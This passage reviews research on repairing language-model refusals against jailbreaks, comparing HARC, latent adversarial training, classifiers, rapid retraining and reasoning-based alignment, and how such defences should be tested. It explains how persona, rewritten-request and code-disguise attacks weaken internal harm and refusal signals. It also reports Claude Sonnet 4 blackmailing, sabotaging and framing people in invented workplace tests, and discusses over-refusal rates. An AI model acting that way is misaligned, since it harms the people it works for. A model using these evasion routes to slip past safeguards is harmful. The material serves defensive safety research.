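
ReFAT treats weakened refusal as the common effect of all attacks. *HARC* diagnoses attacks in more detail by separating harm from refusal. For three kinds of successful attack, it measures the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the template. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
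|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Persona (DAN) | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewritten request (PAIR) | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Request disguised as a coding task (CodeAttack) | Close to that of harmless prompts | Close to that of harmless prompts | Weaker |

This would explain why PAIR appeared to weaken refusal in the ReFAT study. Yu, Do and colleagues measured their feature at the end of the user's turn, where a rewritten request would register as less harmful. But PAIR doesn't fit *HARC*'s conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal signal before the answer begins, because under PAIR that signal stayed active and the model answered anyway.

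The map has only one attack of each kind, so other personas or coding tasks might fall elsewhere on it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the persona and the rewritten requests kept moderate to high levels of both signals, so the contrast was less clear. CodeAttack again looked much like a harmless prompt.

The signals during the answer come from directions based on the average activation over the answer's first 32 tokens. They suggest that a model can detect harm in its own text after missing it in the request. However, the map shows each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaks, so the signals look stronger than they would at a typical token.

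### Raising both signals

The repair, also called HARC, trains a model so that harmful requests activate both signals. Let *p*(harm) be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and *p*(refusal) the similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For each harmful request, training reduces the hinge loss

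*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*(harm)) + max(0, *m* − *p*(refusal)),

where the margin *m* is 0.5. Each signal adds a penalty equal to its shortfall below 0.5, and no penalty once it reaches 0.5.

Suppose a harmful request has a harm similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1. The harm term of the loss is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training pushes only the refusal signal up. If the harm similarity is −0.2 and the refusal similarity is 0.5, the loss is 0.7 and comes entirely from the harm term. If both similarities are zero, the loss is 1. For harmless requests, the loss is the sum of any similarities above zero, so training pushes both signals down.

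The researchers describe this as coupling the two directions, but the two terms are separate, so training could raise both signals on the training requests without making either depend on the other. The directions did become more similar in the trained layers, which suggests that some link formed.

HARC applies a similar loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and uses a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model. The loss on internal signals covers only two to four layers, chosen mainly because harm and refusal are most distinct there.

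The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests per attack. The attack scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the share of harmless XSTest questions the model refused.

| Training | PAIR | Persuasion (PAP) | Nested fiction (DeepInception) | CodeAttack | Mean attack score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.350 | 0.430 | 0.109 |
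| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.455 | 0.157 | 0.239 |
| Preference training | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.157 | 0.067 | 0.488 |
| HARC | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.092 | 0.035 |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.100 |

*HARC* computes its attack success rates by averaging a judge's scores, which run from 1 to 5, and rescaling the average as (mean − 1)/4. An answer that gives a warning or only general information gets a 2. If every answer got a 2, the success rate would be 0.25, even though none of the answers was harmful. The CodeAttack score of 0.290 therefore doesn't mean that the model answered 29% of the requests.

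HARC almost eliminated three of the four attacks. Persuasion and nested fiction are better evidence of transfer because the researchers hadn't used them to draw the map or train the model. But they resemble attacks from the map, since persuasion rewrites a request and nested fiction sets up a role. Ordinary fine-tuning also brought the scores for both attacks below 0.1, without any diagnosis.

### What did the diagnosis add?

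HARC and ordinary fine-tuning used the same harmful requests and refusals. HARC had a lower mean attack score (0.092 compared with 0.157) and refused fewer harmless questions (3.5% compared with 23.9%). But HARC also used the KL penalty, which any developer could add to ordinary fine-tuning without knowing about harm or refusal directions.

The researchers tested that version too. The table gives its results on both models, with attack scores averaged over PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack.

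| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attack score | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: attack score | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Fine-tuning with the KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| HARC | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

On Llama, the KL penalty alone accounts for about 85% of the difference in over-refusal between ordinary fine-tuning and HARC. The remaining difference is seven or eight questions out of 250, which could be chance. The benefit of the diagnosis is clearer in the attack scores, which fell by about half on Llama and by more than half on Qwen when training also targeted the two signals. On Qwen, over-refusal also fell by a further 7 points, which is too large a drop to be explained by chance.

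The diagnosis also suggested that training must cover both the prompt and the answer, because some attacks show their harm only in the answer. The attack scores don't support this. On Llama, the mean score was 0.120 when training targeted only the prompt, 0.113 when it targeted only the answer, and 0.120 when it targeted both. However, targeting both produced the lowest over-refusal on each model.

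Preference training reached a lower mean attack score than HARC on Llama, but it left the model refusing almost half of the harmless questions. The two methods used different training data, so the comparison doesn't show which is better in general. Adding preference training after HARC nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama, although over-refusal rose from 3.5% to 10%. On Qwen, however, the same combination raised the mean attack score from 0.133 to 0.260.

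### Why the coding attack survived

HARC lowered the CodeAttack score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. This was foreseeable from the diagnosis, in which persona attacks and rewritten requests each left one of the two signals active before the answer, but CodeAttack left little of either. After training, the activations for persona attacks and rewritten requests moved towards those of plain harmful requests, while those for CodeAttack stayed close to those of harmless prompts.

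The formula for the researchers' loss doesn't support their explanation that the loss can only amplify an existing signal. They say its gradient grows with the component along each direction, but for an activation of length |*h*| whose cosine similarity with a direction is *p*, the gradient of that similarity has length √(1 − *p*²)/|*h*|, which is largest when *p* is zero. If the training data had included coding attacks with no harm signal, the loss would have pushed hard to create one.

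A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no such attacks. HARC's training used ordinary harmful requests, so it could raise both signals by building on features that already marked them as harmful. A persona prompt still has many of these features, but a request disguised as a coding task has few, so the training has little effect on it. Under either explanation, the diagnosis predicts the failure because it shows which attacks have internal representations least like those of the training examples.

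Adding coding attacks to the training data should help if the problem is missing examples, though that would require knowing the attack in advance. It won't help much if the loss can't create a signal. The researchers suggest including such attacks when calculating the directions, but they haven't tested this.

HARC worked better against CodeAttack on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where it lowered the attack's score from 0.688 to 0.242. The scores for the other three attacks fell below 0.01. A larger model may recognise more of the harm in a coding task, which would give the training more to build on. To check this, researchers would need to measure the two signals under CodeAttack on the 70B model.

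The study's most important omission is adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a specific defense. Every attack it tested existed before HARC, and the researchers say adaptive attacks need testing before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. A CodeAttack prompt can leave both signals weak without being designed to do so, and an attacker who knew about HARC could look for other prompts that do the same. The researchers also didn't test HARC on closed commercial models. They found that someone able to retrain the model could undo HARC about as easily as they could undo ordinary fine-tuning.

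### Training against more kinds of failure

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in four other repairs. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with ReFAT, DeepRefusal and two versions of latent adversarial training, targeted LAT and DAT. Targeted LAT searches for changes that produce a fixed harmful answer, and DAT also generates varied prompts. They then tried seven attacks, including translated requests and CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code.

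The table averages their results over the three models. The attack columns give a judge's average score out of 100 for harmful answers, and the last column gives the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models refused.

| Training | CodeChameleon | Mean of the other six attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 23.9 | 33.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted LAT | 20.6 | 8.0 | 21.5% |
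| ReFAT | 20.0 | 7.6 | 16.7% |
| DeepRefusal | 20.4 | 7.3 | 18.1% |
| DAT | 19.9 | 6.8 | 15.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 7.8 | 4.0 | 12.1% |

The four earlier methods worked well against the other attacks, including some held-out ones. On Qwen, ReFAT lowered the score for translated requests from 15.8 to 5.9, even though translation had played no part in its development. The coding attack's score hardly changed under any of the four. Over-refusal also rose from 10.0% to 29.9% on Llama-3, much more than ReFAT's XSTest results would suggest.

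Chen and colleagues argue that these methods train against too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. Removing the refusal direction or aiming for a fixed answer tends to make a model comply directly, so the model learns to resist only direct compliance. Their method learns 64 changes to the activations at layer 10 and measures the average shift each causes at layer 20. It then looks for changes whose shifts are large, consistent across requests and different from one another.

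To do this, it makes the shifts the columns of a matrix *C* and maximises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For two shifts of length 1, this sum is √2, or about 1.41, if they point the same way, and 2 if they are at right angles. The search therefore favours new kinds of shift over copies of old ones. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these changes, while giving nearly its original answers to harmless requests.

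Some of the changes the search found made the model answer harmful requests in the form of code, though nothing in the search targeted coding behaviour. Others produced role play, other languages or direct compliance. This could explain why the method lowered the CodeChameleon score much more than the other methods did, even though its training data contained no coding attacks. The drop in that score is the best evidence among these repairs that training on internal signals can protect against an attack family that the training prompts didn't cover.

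Chen and colleagues also tried to show that the variety of the changes was responsible. On Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar changes from a set of 512 worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked much better than training with one targeted change. So hundreds of changes aren't necessary. But the researchers didn't test 64 similar changes, so the advantage over a single change could come partly from the larger number of changes.

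The over-refusal results call for some caution because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench. On Mistral, the new method also refused slightly more of the harmless prompts than three of the four earlier methods. None of the seven attacks was designed to get past the new method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed set of vectors covers only changes close to the model's usual activations, whereas real attacks may alter activations in more complicated ways.

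## How should a repair be tested, and what are the alternatives?

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far only against attacks that already existed, and they had used some of those attacks to help design the repairs. Such tests can miss a lot. For example, developers might discover that a model answers harmful requests when users present them as scenes from a play, and then train it to refuse several hundred of these scenes.

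| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests presented as scenes | 60% answered | 2% answered |
| Harmful requests presented as quiz questions | 55% answered | 53% answered |
| Harmless scenes with a violent plot | 3% refused | 35% refused |

The first test used new requests in the same disguise. The model has mostly learned to refuse plays, and the developers would not have noticed without the other two tests.

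### What each test rules out

| Test | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
| Attack families that played no part in the repair | The model only learned to recognise the attacks it trained on |
| Attacks by someone who knows the repair | The repair works only because nobody has tried to get around it |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | The model simply refuses more of everything |
| General ability | The model gives fewer harmful answers because it has become less capable |
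| A second model trained on the same requests | The extra data, not the new method, brought the improvement |

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows why the first test matters. In this study, AI agents proposed and tested training methods for several safety problems, including attacks on the refusals of Phi-4-mini, a small open model. In one experiment, three teams of agents each tried to improve the model's score on a different set of harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the set. But on three refusal tests that a team had not worked on, its winning method changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

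In the main experiment, the agents had to improve on three types of attack at once, and their top method also did better than the original model on a hidden test with a type of attack they had never seen. The scoring encouraged improvement on all three types because it used the geometric mean of the gaps closed. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the gaps would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%.

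A held-out test also becomes less reliable when researchers use it to choose between methods, because the winner's score will probably be too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their finalist partly by its score on the held-out test, so they judged it on new attacks that another model invented.

A model that refuses all of 100 independent harmful requests could still have a true attack success rate of about 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

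### An attacker who knows the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on fixed collections of known attack prompts. Those prompts worked against some earlier model but were not written to beat the defence under test. When researchers adapted their attacks, they got past 12 published defences, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

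*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) uses "adaptive" in a weaker sense, for automated attacks such as PAIR. These attacks are harder to resist than a fixed list because they respond to the model's answers, but they follow the same procedure whatever the defence. A stricter test would give the attacker a description of the repair and time to look for its weak points. The result would still depend on the attacker's skill and budget, so researchers need to report what the attacker could see and how many tries they had.

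### Over-refusal, ability and matched data

The single-test experiment on Phi-4-mini also shows that over-refusal can be mistaken for safety. On one set of harmful requests, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On another set, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. After one rejected method was applied, the model helped with only about 6% of harmless requests.

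The check on general ability was less strict. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a loss of up to about 11 points could pass. The method selected for jailbreaks passed even though it lowered the score on a test of following instructions by roughly 10 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. If scores are near 50% and there is no true loss, researchers would need about 2,100 questions per model to rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

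Repair methods should be compared on the same data because a new method usually comes with new examples, which could themselves explain an improvement. The comparison of HARC with ordinary fine-tuning was useful because both used the same harmful requests.

### Separate classifiers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. It blocked many attacks of types it had not seen before and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

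Attackers could get past this version by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore trained a classifier to read the answer together with the request. To save computation, they later added a first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the final version, this first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations. It passes on about 5.5% of conversations, and for those, the system combines the probe's score with the main classifier's.

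Paid testers looked for attacks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as serious, an attack had to get the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
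| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

These testers were adapting to the defence, which makes the results more convincing than those from a fixed list of attacks. The ranking of the four systems is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious attacks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the effort and rewards varied. No tester found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Experts outside the paid programme did find such attacks on the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of work.

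A filter can also block many legitimate requests in one field while barely raising the overall refusal rate. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a legitimate question about a dangerous virus, and the filter blocks half of these. That would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, but virologists would find the assistant nearly useless. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they sometimes blocked harmless requests.

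### Retraining after each new attack

Another option is to accept that some attacks will succeed and respond to them quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six attack types and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations per type. They trained a classifier on these variations to block similar prompts. The average attack success rate across three models fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as the same trick with a different code.

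The altered versions still belonged to the six families, so the experiment doesn't test protection against other families of attack. Its test for over-refusal was also lenient. The harmless prompts came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose makers had filtered out inappropriate content, and that filtering probably removed many harmless requests that sound harmful.

Rapid retraining also depends on noticing that an attack has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can detect harmful answers after the model has given them, so the first attacker still gets an answer. That may be tolerable if the answer is a rude joke, but not if it is help with a weapon.

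Later systems try to find new attacks sooner. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike those it has seen and learns from them, while keeping more of its earlier training than ordinary guard models do. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that a harmful prompt resembling ordinary traffic may never trigger this process, so it searches production traffic for failures instead, with some human confirmation. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) learns from blocked attempts as well as successful ones, since an attacker learns from both.

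### Reasoning about a written policy

A developer can also train the model to think through a safety policy before it answers. In the usual method, called deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. Developers discard poor examples, remove the policy from the prompts, and train another model on the remaining examples, so that model has to recall and apply the policy by itself. Many developers add reinforcement learning afterwards.

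Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, tested a similar method against ordinary refusal training. They trained two Llama-3.1 base models on the same 5,000 harmful requests, with either plain refusals or reasoning that ended in refusal. The guidelines for this reasoning were to work in steps, check progress and rate the safety of what the model had written. The table shows attack success rates.

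| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play prompts from the internet | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Encoded requests | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

None of these attacks was in the training data, so reasoning transferred better than plain refusals. More refusal examples were a poor substitute for reasoning. When Wang and colleagues increased the harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 and the ordinary ones from 2,500 to 30,000, the refusal-trained 8B model became more vulnerable to role play, encoding and persuasion. Of the disguised attacks, only past tense became less successful.

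Average scores for coding, mathematics and tool use were slightly higher with reasoning than with refusals. Those tests don't cover harmless requests that sound harmful, so some of the added safety could have come from greater caution.

A test is no longer held out once its results are used to revise the repair, as happened with PAIR. After examining successful PAIR attacks, Wang and colleagues added a guideline about invented roles to the prompt, and the attack's success rate against the 70B reasoning model fell from 58% to 4%. The drop shows that the model could use new guidance, but it is not a held-out result.

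Two methods that train on internal signals did better still on some attacks. On Llama-3-8B, persuasion succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training, 2% after latent adversarial training, and 4% after representation rerouting, which disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. Wang and colleagues used published models trained with the latter two methods, so the training data differed. Peng and colleagues report that attackers publicly broke representation rerouting within hours of its release. Its low score on a fixed set of attacks therefore did not reliably predict how well it would resist determined attackers.

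Training on reasoning can also leave old behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on reasoning from larger ones. They then collected eight answers to each harmful request. Many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time, and the unsafe answers were closer to what the model would have predicted before the training. Choosing the answer whose activations differed most from the original model's reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests, relative to taking a single answer, but it lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

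### Do reasons work better than more examples?

A model can reason about a request without knowing why a rule exists. The best evidence for teaching models the reasons behind rules comes from tests of misconduct by AI agents, not from tests of refusal.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would resort to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in invented workplace scenarios. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered this only to 15%. When the assistant in those examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and gave better results on a broader set of tests.

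In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They trained models on documents about one of three policies, using the same amount of text for each. All three policies had the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained them, and the third added many subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse breaking it. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

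A study that did test refusal found no such advantage. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on five rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. One version of the training gave no reasons for the rules, another said the rules applied because the model's constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from American interests. All three made the model less likely to answer harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems.

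The researchers then rewarded the models for answering such requests. After 60 steps, the models trained on the rules answered 60% of new requests, compared with 82% for the original model, and after 120 steps there was little difference. The kind of reason also made little difference. But "America's lead in AI depends on trust" is an odd reason not to help someone make a weapon, so this is a weak test of whether good reasons help. Rewarding harmful answers also tests something different from an unfamiliar attack.

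A model may discuss the relevant reasons and still not act on them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or open to exceptions. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reason for an exception but declined to help. This is over-refusal rather than a successful attack, but it suggests that teaching a model better reasons may not be enough to change when it refuses.

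### Is diagnosis necessary?

The case against relying on diagnosis is that developers can get good results from broad coverage and several layers of defence. Anthropic's probe learns from labelled conversations and doesn't require anyone to know how refusal works. A classifier can stop both attacks that hide the harm and attacks that block the refusal. OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers and later detection of misuse. It also runs internal and external tests to find and fix vulnerabilities to jailbreaks.

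Automated search might further reduce the need for human diagnosis. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave some teams of agents researchers' ideas for resisting jailbreaks as a starting point, and these teams did no better than those that chose their own approach. But even without new ideas from people, the agents were building on earlier diagnosis, since they had read the research literature and their methods for resisting jailbreaks combined safety training with changes to the refusal direction.

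Diagnosing failures also helped researchers develop the alternatives. Anthropic's researchers replaced the separate classifiers after learning how attacks got past them. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's misconduct and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Neither team had to find a refusal direction.

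Knowing why an attack works is most useful where other safeguards are missing. The weapons classifiers cover only a few subjects, so the model's own training matters more for most other requests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system message improved its answers. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out both the classifier and those instructions, so the only safeguards left are changes made to the model itself.

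Comparisons between commercial models can't show how much diagnosis adds. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but successive models differ in too many ways to attribute these results to one training method. A fairer test would be to give two teams the same model, data and computing budget, show only one of them the results of a diagnosis, and have outside attackers try to break both repairs.
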